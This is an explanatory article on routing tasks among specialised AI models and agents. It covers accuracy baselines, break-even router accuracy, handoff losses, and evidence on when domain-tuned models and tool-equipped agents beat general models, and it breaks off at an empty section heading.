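# Routing tasks to specialised AI agents and models: when it beats a single model and when it fails

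## What routing means and what it is measured against

Routing uses several artificial intelligence models in place of one. A program called a router predicts which of the available models will handle each incoming task best and sends the task there. This can help because different models fail on different tasks. If one model is strong in mathematics and another in programming, a system that picks the right one each time should make fewer mistakes than either does alone. In practice, the benefit depends on how much the models differ and how often the router predicts correctly. Where agents pass work on to one another, it also depends on what information is lost when they do.

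### From question to answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in reply to text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus tools, such as a memory or a web browser, and the code that connects the model to them, called scaffolding. The agent uses these to pursue a goal over many steps. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents.

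Suppose a tutoring service for engineering students receives questions on algebra, electrical circuits and code. It has a pool of three models to choose from. One is a generalist, the model that would receive every question if there were no router. The other two are specialists, one in algebra and one in coding, whose training, tools or instructions are meant to make them better than other models at that kind of task. A specialist can be a separately trained model, or the same model as the generalist with a calculator and different instructions. *Towards Generalized Routing* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 as an example of a generalist, Med-PaLM as a model for medicine and Cursor's agent as a specialist in writing code.

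Most routers have a predictor and a selector, according to *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The predictor gives each model in the pool a score for its chance of answering correctly, and the selector picks the model with the highest score. Suppose a student asks for the current through one resistor in a circuit with two batteries. Based only on the question, the predictor gives the generalist 0.7, the algebra specialist 0.6 and the coding specialist 0.2, so the router sends the question to the generalist. Passing on a task and its context in this way is called a handoff. The generalist then works out the current, and the student sees that one answer.

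A slightly different router might have chosen the algebra specialist, because circuit problems turn into simultaneous equations. If that specialist solves equations well but misreads circuits, the student gets a wrong answer even though another model in the pool would have given the right one. This is called misrouting, and the student has no way of noticing it.

Some routers label the question by category, such as "circuit", and then look up which model handles that category. Others directly predict which model will solve it, as in the example. The term "task classifier" covers both. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes the first kind when it recommends routing for tasks that fall into distinct categories and that a classifier can tell apart accurately. The resistor question, however, does not fit neatly into one category. Pools can also mix models with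 agents. Guo and colleagues built a router that first checks whether any specialised agent suits the request, and chooses among plain language models only if none does.

### Voting, cascades and mixtures of experts

A service could instead put the resistor question to all three models and merge their replies, for instance by majority vote. The literature does not always distinguish this from routing. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "ensemble" for all such multi-model methods. It classes routing as "ensemble before inference" (inference means running a model), alongside methods that blend the models' outputs during generation and methods that compare finished answers. The practical difference is large, though, because a router has to select a model before any answer exists, while a voting system works from several finished answers.

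A cascade tries one model, usually a small and fast one, and passes the question to a stronger model only if the first answer looks unreliable. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routers from cascades by the number of decisions they make. A router chooses a model once, while a cascade works in sequence and can check an answer before moving to the next model. Real systems often combine routing and cascading.

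Mixture-of-experts models cause more confusion because they also contain a "router" and "experts". *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts layer as a set of many small networks. A learned router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of one), separately in each such layer. A single question about a resistor involves hundreds of these choices, all inside one model.

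These experts also do not specialise in subjects such as algebra or medicine. For each expert in one layer of the open model gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 internal features that best predicted when the router would pick it, and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have had all 20 in one cluster, but the average was 11.3 clusters, not far from the roughly 16.6 that random sorting would give. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found somewhat more specialisation, though experts in the six models they examined still served several domains at once. Experts that held an outsized share of one domain's neurons also received more of that domain's tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. A mixture-of-experts model therefore counts as one member of a pool, and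 its success is not evidence that routing whole questions works.

### Accuracy and cost

People build routers to get more answers right than any single model would, or to save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Much of the literature is about saving money. Chen and colleagues list the goals of 25 routing methods, and cost is a goal for 20 of them, while performance is the only goal for the other five.

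Many methods put both aims into one formula. In the version that *The Routing Plateau* uses, the router picks the model with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × estimated chance of a right answer − λ × cost,

where cost is on a comparable scale and the operator sets λ somewhere between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts, and at λ = 1 only price does.

A router that answers as many questions correctly as the strongest model, at half the price, saves money but does not improve accuracy. Testing for savings and testing for accuracy also call for different pools of models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routing for accuracy with 20 small models of about the same size, and the trade-off between accuracy and cost with 13 leading commercial and open models of very unequal strength and price. It used similar-sized models for the accuracy test because larger models usually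 do better, so choosing between a large and a small one is trivial if only accuracy counts. Moslem and Kelleher write that well-designed routers can outperform even the most powerful single model. That may be true, but a study of savings can show it only if it also reports how the router's accuracy compares with that model's.

### Three yardsticks

To judge a router's accuracy, an evaluator must first run every test question through every model in the pool and record which models answered correctly. The table below shows invented results for five of the tutoring service's questions.

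| Question | Generalist | Algebra specialist | Coding specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Algebra | right | right | wrong |
| 2. Algebra | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3. Circuit | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4. Coding | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5. Coding | wrong | wrong | right |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The best single model is the one with the highest accuracy over the whole workload, here the generalist with 60%. It is the relevant baseline because the service can use it without building a router. Which model is best depends on the workload. If four questions in five were algebra like the first two and the fifth were about a circuit, the algebra specialist would score 80% and the generalist 60%, so the specialist would become the baseline. Researchers also differ in how they choose the best model. Li and colleagues choose it in hindsight, from the test results. Lu, Kjorvezir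 and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, choose it on one set of questions and score it on another. Their method is closer to what an operator can do, while choosing in hindsight sets a slightly harder baseline to beat.

A task-type table is a fixed list that assigns one model to each kind of task. Here it would give algebra to the algebra specialist and circuits to the generalist. It could give coding to either the generalist or the coding specialist, since they tie at one out of two. The table scores 80%. Li and colleagues include a version of this baseline called Dataset Oracle, which sends every question in a test set to whichever model did best on that set. The table involves no learning, but something has to supply the type of each question. Benchmark questions are already labelled, and in the tutoring service the student might pick a subject from a menu. If a learned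 router only matches the table, it has learned only to tell task types apart.

The oracle is an imaginary router that knows the results beforehand and picks a model that answered correctly whenever there is one. It scores 100% here. A majority vote among the same three models would do much worse, because the first question is the only one that most of them answer correctly. The oracle gap is the difference between a system's score and the oracle's. It is 40 points for the best single model and 20 for a router that does as well as the table. *The Routing Plateau* treats the oracle as an upper bound that no deployed system can match, since it depends on results that aren't available when a real router has to choose.

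Let Y(i, m) be 1 if model m answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise. The best single model's score is the highest average of Y that any one model achieves over all the questions. The oracle's score is the average of the largest Y on each question. The task-type table uses the model with the highest average within each kind of question. When all three are calculated from the same results, the table therefore cannot score below the best single model or above the oracle. This does not hold for new questions, where a table based on last month's results may well score lower than a single generalist model.

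To gain the last 20 points, a router would have to send questions 4 and 5 to different models, even though both are about code. It couldn't rely on the subject, so it would have to find something in the wording that separates the question the coding specialist can solve from the one it can't.

Question 1 raises a smaller problem because two models get it right. Some evaluations name one winner per question and count how often the router picks it. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues show that this is misleading when several models tie for the best result. If the evaluation picks one of n tied models at random as the winner, a router that never makes a mistake will still match the winner only 1/n of the time, which is half the time on question 1. A sounder measure is whether the chosen model's answer was right.

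Many weak comparisons use a random router instead, or the average model in the pool, which gives the same expected score. A random choice among the three models is right 40% of the time (six right answers in fifteen cells). A router that scores 60% beats it by 20 points, but sending everything to the generalist would also score 60%. Adding a fourth model that gets every question wrong lowers the random baseline to 30% and leaves the best single model, the table and the oracle unchanged. A router that had learned only to avoid the fourth model would then look like an improvement. Li and colleagues therefore treat the random router as a lower bound, and Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that a benchmark can seem to reward routing when the comparison is with a weak router, even though nothing in it beats the simplest stable choices. The useful threshold is the break-even router accuracy, the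 share of tasks a router must send correctly to match the generalist.

### The algorithm selection problem

John Rice set out this problem in 1976, long before language models, and called it the algorithm selection problem. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (Kotthoff, 2012) describes Rice's model as a set of problems, a set of algorithms and a measure of how well each algorithm performs on each problem. The task is to find a mapping from problems to algorithms that gives high performance. A refined version adds features, which are properties of a problem that a program can use to choose an algorithm. Rice called finding good features "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of algorithm selection. The best single model and the oracle also come from this field, where they are called the single best solver and the virtual best solver.

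Algorithm selection has been very successful in logic. A satisfiability solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, compared seven solvers on formulas that at least one of them could solve in 20 minutes. Kcnfs06 solved 81% of the randomly generated formulas and 13% of the industrial ones, while Eureka solved 40% of the random formulas and 84% of the industrial ones. Selection helps when solvers differ this much. Their system, also called SATzilla, predicted each solver's running time from features such as the number of variables, then ran the solver with the shortest predicted time. It won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. On a mixed collection of formulas it took 159 seconds on average, against 389 for the best single solver, though some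 of the gain came from two quick solvers that it tried on every formula before choosing. For hard combinatorial problems in general, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, report that the best selectors closed between 25% and 96% of the gap between the single best solver and the oracle.

The case for selecting among solvers rests on measured differences between particular solvers on particular problems, and it has to be made again for language models. Some people argue that routing must help wherever there are several methods, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Kotthoff points out that the theorems would also apply to the selector, which would lose on some problems whatever it gained on others. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues call the analogy between algorithm selection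 and language model routing useful but incomplete. Language models are mostly marked right or wrong, so they tie often, whereas solvers compared on running time rarely do. On half the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, at least 76% of the 66 models in the study's pool shared the top score.

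## How accurate a router must be before routing pays

An operator who knows how often a router picks each model for each type of task, and how accurate each model is on that type, can calculate how the whole system will score.

### The routed-accuracy formula

Let p(t) be the share of the workload that belongs to task type t. Let c(t, k) be the share of type-t tasks that the router sends to model k. Set out as a grid, with types as rows and models as columns, these shares make up the router's confusion matrix. Finally, let a(t, k) be the accuracy of model k on tasks of type t. The accuracy of the routed system is then

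A = Σₜ p(t) × Σₖ c(t, k) × a(t, k).

For each type, the inner sum averages the models' accuracies, weighted by how often the router picks each model. The outer sum averages the results over the types, weighted by how common each type is.

The table below applies the formula to the tutoring service, using invented figures. Each middle cell shows the share of questions the router sends to that model and, in brackets, the model's accuracy on that type of question.

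| Type | Share of workload | Generalist | Algebra specialist | Coding specialist | Routed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50% | 5% (74%) | 90% (85%) | 5% (55%) | 83.0% |
| Circuits | 20% | 70% (70%) | 30% (50%) | 0% (40%) | 64.0% |
| Coding | 30% | 10% (76%) | 0% (30%) | 90% (88%) | 86.8% |

The routed system scores 80.3% overall, compared with 73.8% for the generalist alone and 82.9% for a system whose router always identifies the question type correctly. Routing is clearly worthwhile here, but students with circuit questions are worse off. The generalist would answer 70% of their questions correctly, while the routed system answers 64% correctly because its router mistakes three in ten circuit questions for algebra.

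### The break-even point

A simpler version is enough for a first estimate. Suppose each task has one right specialist, which answers a share s of its own tasks correctly, while a wrong specialist answers a share w. The generalist answers a share g. If the router picks the right specialist a share r of the time, the system scores

A = r × s + (1 − r) × w.

Setting A equal to g and solving for r gives the break-even router accuracy:

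r* = (g − w) / (s − w).

With s = 80%, w = 50% and g = 74%, the break-even accuracy r* is 24/30, or 80%. A router that is right 90% of the time brings the system to 77%, three points above the generalist. If a new release lifts the generalist to 78% and nothing else changes, r* rises to 28/30, or 93%, and the same router leaves the system one point behind. At g = 80%, even a perfect router only matches the generalist. Above that, r* exceeds 100%, so no router can beat the generalist by matching tasks to these specialists.

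The value of w matters as much as the other two. If wrong specialists still got 70% right, a router facing the 78% generalist would need to be right only 80% of the time. If they got 20% right, it would need to be right 97% of the time. Oh, Kong and Shin (2026), in *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning*, describe the accuracy lost to misrouting as roughly the misrouting rate times the drop in accuracy at the wrong expert, or (1 − r) × (s − w). Routing beats the generalist when that loss is smaller than s − g.

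Their experts are image classifiers, each trained on one style of picture, such as clipart or photographs. On one benchmark the router misrouted 16.2% of images, and accuracy fell by at most 1.15 points. On another it misrouted 11.9%, but accuracy fell by up to 2.62 points. The losses are small because all the experts learn the same classes, so the clipart expert may still recognise a doodle of a bicycle. Oh and colleagues also raised w by starting each new expert from the weights of the previous one. In deepfake detection, where guessing gives 50%, this raised later experts' accuracy on earlier kinds of image from 59.4% to 82.1%. Improving the experts' accuracy on misrouted inputs is therefore an alternative to making the router more accurate.

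Language models offer examples at both ends of the scale. In *Adaptive Minds*, Shekar and Krishnan (2025) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a set of adapters, each a small set of added weights that specialises the model in one task. The last column below gives break-even points calculated from their results, pessimistically assuming that a wrong specialist never answers correctly (w = 0), so the true break-even points cannot be higher than those shown.

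| Task | Generalist | Specialist | Highest possible r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (SQL) | 12.3% | 41.7% | 29% |
| Shell commands | 8.4% | 17.3% | 49% |
| Quantum programming | 10.6% | 15.2% | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 98% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 69.2% | 67.2% | none |

Even an inaccurate router is worth using where the generalist performs poorly. In mathematics, the generalist was already good and the adapters changed little, so routing could add almost nothing.

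Pools of current models can resemble the bottom of this table. In *Scout Before You Route* (2026), deepseek-v4-flash was the most accurate model or within 1.6 points of it on all nine datasets. A perfect task-type table could therefore improve on that model by at most 1.6 points on any dataset. If accuracy were 20 points lower on misrouted questions, misrouting 8% of questions would cancel a 1.6-point gain. At its most accurate setting, the paper's router scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best model on seven of the nine datasets.

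### Why overall router accuracy misleads

The tutoring service's router sends 86% of questions to the best model for their type. If it made the same number of mistakes but sent all its misjudged coding questions to the algebra specialist and none to the generalist, its accuracy would still be 86%, but the system's score would fall from 80.3% to 78.9%. Every mistake lowers the router's accuracy by the same amount, but in practice some lower the system's score far more than others.

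*Multi-Expert Routing for Multi-Domain Low-Resource OCR* (Chen, Ma and Kuo, 2026) describes an extreme case, a system that transcribes historical Manchu documents with a specialist for each style of writing. Sending a page of regular script to the running-script specialist raises the share of wrong characters from 0.30% to 0.79%. Sending running script to the regular-script specialist raises it from 4.83% to 47.09%, which makes the transcription useless. The router got 147 of 148 test pages right, and its one mistake, on a regular-script page, did no visible harm. If it had instead mistaken one of the 13 running-script pages for regular script, its accuracy would still have been 99.3%, but the average error on running script would have risen to about 8%.

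Misrouting also seems to reduce accuracy more for coding than for mathematics in *ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026), a router for small open models. On a school mathematics test, the mathematics specialist solved 86.3% of the problems it received, while other models solved 73.7% of those the router sent to them instead. On coding problems, the specialist solved 67.5% and the other models 15.6%. The comparison is only indicative, because the specialists and the other models received different problems, and those sent to the other models may have been harder.

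A router can also score well without having learned anything. Of the 148 Manchu pages, 125 are in regular script, so a program that labelled every page "regular" would be right 84% of the time. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes language model routers that almost always picked the most common label, a small model. They reached 79.3% accuracy on 3,000 general instructions, the same as if they had picked that label every time. The resulting answers were 7.9 points less accurate than the oracle's on those instructions and 44 points less accurate on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

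Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that when errors have unequal costs, a classifier should choose the label with the lowest expected cost, which is not always the most likely label. Suppose the tutoring service's router thinks a question is 55% likely to be algebra and 45% likely to be coding. According to the table of accuracies, the algebra specialist would be right 60% of the time on such a question, the coding specialist 70% and the generalist 75%. The router should therefore choose the generalist, even though "algebra" is the most likely label. An operator can use the same calculation to set a confidence threshold below which the router chooses the generalist.

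Specialists for rare task types can also look more useful than they are. A specialist that beats the generalist by 30 points on 2% of the workload adds 0.6 points to overall accuracy, even with perfect routing. Wrongly sending it other tasks can easily cancel that gain. If the router sends it 3% of all other tasks, and accuracy on those falls by 25 points, the system loses about 0.7 points and ends up worse than before. Benchmarks that weight every task type equally can hide this problem. With eight types, the same specialist would seem to add 3.75 points. The operator may still want the specialist if errors on the rare type are especially serious, but overall accuracy is then the wrong measure.

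### What a loss at each handoff does

The formula assumes that the specialist receives the task intact. If every handoff drops or garbles something, at a cost of h points of accuracy, the break-even point becomes

r* = (g + h − w) / (s − w).

With s = 80%, w = 50% and g = 74%, a loss of 3 points raises r* from 80% to 90%, and a loss of 6 points erases the specialists' advantage. Against the 78% generalist, a loss of 2 points erases it. A simple router that forwards the student's question word for word may lose nothing. The risk arises when one agent summarises the work so far and another continues from the summary.

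Each handoff in a chain adds another loss. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) adds these losses on a logarithmic scale, so each handoff multiplies the chance of success by e^(−h), where h is now the loss on that scale. At h = 0.02, one handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%, and three lower it by about 6%. Three such handoffs would cut s from 80% to 75.3% and w from 50% to 47.1%, raising the break-even point against a 74% generalist from 80% to 95%. The model also includes a benefit from handoffs, because a new agent starts from a short summary, while a single agent's context grows with every step, which can make later steps more likely to fail. Splitting the work improves the chance of success if this benefit is larger than the handoff losses.

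Multiplying success rates is only a rough guide. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks on what agents pass to one another, points out that failures are not independent, because later agents build on earlier output. An invented discount, for example, becomes a wrong invoice. A fixed h per handoff does not account for errors that grow this way.

### A check against HAMMR

*HAMMR* (Castrejon, Mensink and colleagues, 2024) contains enough figures to apply the formula to a real system, which answers questions about images. A dispatcher agent decides which of eight types a question is, such as counting objects, reading text in the image or looking up facts about a landmark, and calls the specialist agent for that type. Each specialist is the same language model, PaLM 2, with its own instructions, worked examples and tools. The researchers compared this system with one generic agent, whose single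 long prompt contained all the tools and examples.

The generic agent scored 24.0%, HAMMR 40.3%, and the specialists 42.9% when each received only questions of its own type. These scores are equally weighted averages over the eight question types. Most types require an exact match with the reference answer, while the encyclopedic questions and those about text in images use more lenient scoring. The dispatcher chose the right specialist 87% of the time.

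If routing errors fall evenly over the types, putting r = 87%, s = 42.9% and A = 40.3% into the formula gives a w of about 23%, which would put the break-even point against the generic agent between 5% and 6%. A random choice among the eight specialists would be right 12.5% of the time, so on these figures almost any dispatcher would have beaten the generic agent.

The errors were uneven across question types. HAMMR lost 6.8 points relative to the specialists on simple encyclopedic questions, 5.7 on questions about text in images, and almost nothing on four other types. The dispatcher often misclassified encyclopedic questions that need two lookups as ones that need one. It also classified questions about text as counting questions when they concerned a number. The estimate of w is therefore rough. The estimated average loss per misrouted question is more reliable, at roughly 20 points (the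 2.6 points lost overall, divided by the 13% of questions that were misrouted).

HAMMR's large margin is due in good part to a weak generalist. From a sample of failures, Castrejon and colleagues estimated that faulty tool calls, often to tools that did not exist, made the generic agent fail on about a fifth of all questions, compared with 3% for HAMMR. Without any routing, the vision-language models Gemini Pro 1.0 and PaLI-X scored 46.1% and 52.0%, far better than the generic agent. Both also beat the specialists' 42.9%, so even perfect routing to those specialists would have done worse than using either model alone.

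The researchers then rebuilt the specialists with PaLI-X as the tool for examining images. HAMMR reached 57.0%, five points more than PaLI-X alone, but PaLI-X alone was better on four of the eight task types, and by more than 20 points on text in images. A table that routed those four types to PaLI-X and the rest to HAMMR would have scored 60.4% on the same results. All these models are old, and PaLM 2 could read only 8,192 tokens at a time, so its trouble with a long prompt is poor evidence of how a current model would handle one.

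Shekar and Krishnan's adapters provide a somewhat newer check of the formula. On two kinds of database query, the base model scored zero, the specialists scored 39.3% and 59.0%, and the router was right 92% and 95% of the time. With w = 0, the formula gives 36.2% and 56.1%, and the routed system scored 38.0% and 58.0%. On a third task, removing personal details from text, the router was right 99% of the time, which should have given at least 78%, but the system scored 74.0%. With only 100 to 300 questions per task, differences of this size may be due to chance.

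### Where the formula breaks down

Treating s, w and g as constants is the largest simplification. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, compared a strong and a weak model on questions of varying difficulty. Both tend to succeed on the easiest questions and fail on the hardest, so the strong model's advantage is greatest in between. When the budget allowed the strong model to answer a fifth of the questions, giving it moderately hard ones (the 60th to 80th percentile of difficulty) raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with giving it the hardest fifth. The effect of a router's mistakes also depends on which questions it misroutes. If it mostly misroutes questions that no model can answer, those mistakes don't reduce accuracy, and the formula with average values of s and w will be too pessimistic. Measuring each model on the tasks that the router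 sends it, and on those that it wrongly sends elsewhere, corrects for this.

A routed system can also score above s. Oh and colleagues found that one set of deepfake detectors scored higher with the router than when every image went to its designated expert, because another expert was sometimes correct where the designated one failed. A router that predicts which model will solve each question could exploit such cases systematically. The rule that no router helps once g exceeds s therefore holds only for routers that choose by task type.

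The simple version also assumes that every task has a specialist. Shekar and Krishnan tested their system on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without training an adapter for it. Sending each question to one of the existing specialists scored 20.7 points below the base model, mainly because the specialists gave their answers in the wrong format. Format can also distort g. On a legal classification task, the base model scored zero and the specialist 84%, but the scorer accepted only a numerical label and the base model had been writing out the category's name or code. Clearer instructions to the base model might have produced part of that gain.

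Close to the break-even point, measurement error can decide the result. At s = 80% and w = 50%, a one-point error in g moves r* by more than three points. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran 14 models twice on the same 294 questions with identical settings, and 5.37% of the right-or-wrong results changed. Many of these changes cancel out in an average, but the best model never led the next by more than 8 questions, and five different models came first under ten ways of scoring. With margins this thin, an operator may not know which model to use for g.

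The mix of tasks can change too. If, in the week before an exam, 70% of the tutoring service's questions were about circuits and 15% each were about algebra and coding, the routed system would score 70.3% and the generalist 71.5%, with no change to the router or the models.

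## What makes one agent or model better than another at a kind of task

Routing can improve accuracy only where a specialist beats the generalist on some kind of task that the router can recognise. A specialist may differ from the generalist in its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its tools, its instructions, or how much other material it processes while answering. Developers often change several of these at once, so it isn't always clear which change produced a measured advantage.

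### Different weights

Domain fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on material from one field, such as medicine. In continual pre-training, the model learns to predict more text, all of it from that field. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well.

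Testing the same model before and after tuning gives the clearest evidence. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, 2026) trained three general models on 7.3 million German medical web documents and tested them on German medical exam questions. Chen, Xie and colleagues (*HuatuoGPT-3*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen3.8-27B, an open general model, into a medical one. He, Gu and colleagues (*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, 2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents and asked models to find them. They compared two finance models, Dianjin-R1-7B and Fin-R1, with the general model both are based on.

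| Test (scores out of 100) | Before tuning | After tuning | Stronger generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| German medical exams | 49.7 (Mistral-7B) | 56.3 | 71.9 (Mistral-Small-24B) |
| Written clinical answers (HealthBench Professional) | 33.3 (Qwen3.8-27B) | 71.4 | 62.5 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Hard medical exam questions (MedXpertQA) | 40.8 (Qwen3.8-27B) | 48.1 | 64.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Errors in financial documents | 9.9 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 15.8 and 3.2 | 40.0 (Qwen3-8B) |

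Tuning raised the score in four of these five before-and-after comparisons, but a larger or newer generalist was still ahead on three of the four tests.

The exception, HealthBench Professional, scores written answers against lists of points that physicians think a good answer should contain. In part of HuatuoGPT-3's training, an AI grader similarly checked each answer against such a list. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only correct multiple-choice answers barely improved written answers, while rewarding only written answers gave weaker exam results. Much of the 38-point gain may therefore come from learning what a complete clinical answer looks like, which is useful to a physician but doesn't make the model better at medicine in general. HuatuoGPT-3 roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on two easier exams and scored 16 points lower on the hardest. Because requests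 for written clinical answers and difficult diagnostic puzzles are both "medical", a router choosing between the two models would need to tell them apart.

The finance results also depend on how closely the training matches the task. Training on other financial tasks helped one model a little and made the other worse, but when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on error detection itself, its F1 score rose by 10.7 points. F1 combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the model found. The newer generalist, Qwen3-8B, beat the finance models mostly because of its step-by-step reasoning. With that reasoning switched off, it scored only 17.4, barely more than the better finance model.

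*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 28-billion-parameter model tuned for German tax law earned 28% of the points on university exams in the subject. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model more than twice its size, earned 19%, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model 24 times its size, earned 39%. The researchers generated the tuned model's training data from exam material of the same kind as the test, which probably raised its score, and the other two models are now old.

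Tuning can also make a model worse, even in the field it was tuned for. One of Doll and colleagues' tuned models mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12 before tuning. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma-2 2B lost about 6 points on a test of truthfulness after training on healthcare or finance, but only about 1 after training on law. Another small model gained 2 points after training on law or finance.

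### When a medical product meets a general model

Finished products are harder to compare because they differ from general models in more than their weights. OpenEvidence, for example, answers physicians' questions with references to the medical literature. In Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 US physicians compared anonymised answers to 620 questions that other physicians had asked OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. This difference was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

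Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone had found the opposite. In their study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and its competitor UpToDate Expert AI (reported in Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*).

Both studies have weaknesses that may have favoured the winner. In the first, OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of those it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14.1 points on questions from the independent HealthBench. The NYU team used public benchmarks whose answers the general models may have seen in training, and had AI models grade the results. It then added 100 real clinical questions and had 12 physicians grade the answers.

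Feng and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the NYU study's because physicians already take different questions to different tools. The real questions in the NYU study came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, while those in Feng and colleagues' study came from OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. If many physicians do the same, both studies could be right about the questions they used.

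A third comparison supports the idea that "medicine" is too broad a category. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. The systems scored almost equally on recall of clinical guidelines, each answering at least 311 of 319 questions correctly. On written clinical scenarios, the medical model Baichuan-M4 earned 65.8% of the points, the best general model 45.3% and OpenEvidence 36.3%. On cases built from real laboratory reports, OpenEvidence came first with 44.7% and Baichuan-M4 second with 37.4%.

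The laboratory cases fell into 13 categories, and five different systems each led at least one. Some of this variation is probably chance, because a few categories were very small (autoimmune diseases had six cases). Zhao and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems as a class from two examples, one of which they could test only through its website. Still, a table that routes by task type and has a single entry for medicine could not use any of these differences.

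Smaller medical models also do better only on particular tasks. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma outperformed nearly all general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on management plans, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *MEDSYN* (2026) found that medical models outscored proprietary general ones in cardiology and respiratory medicine, by 64.1% to 60.0%. That was the medical models' strongest result among eight specialties, and picking the best of eight after the fact tends to exaggerate an advantage.

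### Different tools

A tool lets an agent do something that its model does badly or not at all. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps in chemistry. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 29 tools, including a database search, a program for running Python code and several predictors of chemical reactions. The agent repeatedly reasoned, called a tool and read the result. The table compares each model's accuracy with and without the tools.

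| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a molecule from its structure code | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| Predicting drug side effects | 44% | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
| Working out starting materials for a product | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| School and college exam questions (MMLU) | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
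| College calculations (SciBench) | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate-level questions (GPQA) | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

On the first four tasks, the tools supplied an ability the models largely lacked. The models already had most of the chemistry knowledge they needed for the exam questions, and adding tools lowered accuracy on those questions in five of the six comparisons.

Yu and colleagues examined the GPT-4o agent's failures with a chemist's help. On the specialised tasks, over 99% of the errors came from the tools, mostly because of wrong predictions. On the MMLU questions, over 90% were reasoning errors, such as applying a false fact or choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis. The researchers suggest that the model had too much to do at once, since it had to understand the question, select tools and interpret their output, and that some tool outputs confused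 it. They did not test either explanation separately.

The agent could have ignored its tools and answered as the plain model would, but it failed to do so. A router could make that choice for it. Suppose half of a workload consists of naming molecules and half of MMLU questions. GPT-4o alone would score about 40%, the agent with tools 70.5%, and a table that sends each half to the better of the two 75%. Routing therefore adds about 5 points over the agent with tools, which is the best single choice. Comparing the routed system with plain GPT-4o instead would overstate the benefit of routing, because most of that 35-point gain comes from the tools.

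Both models date from 2024, and current ones may lose less performance when they have tools they don't need. In Feng and colleagues' later comparison, all three general models could search the web, yet physicians rated OpenEvidence's sources higher, and its win rate was 38.8 percentage points above its loss rate. This is some indirect evidence that specialised tools are still useful when general ones are available, but the study cannot separate the effect of better search from that of different training or instructions.

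### Different instructions

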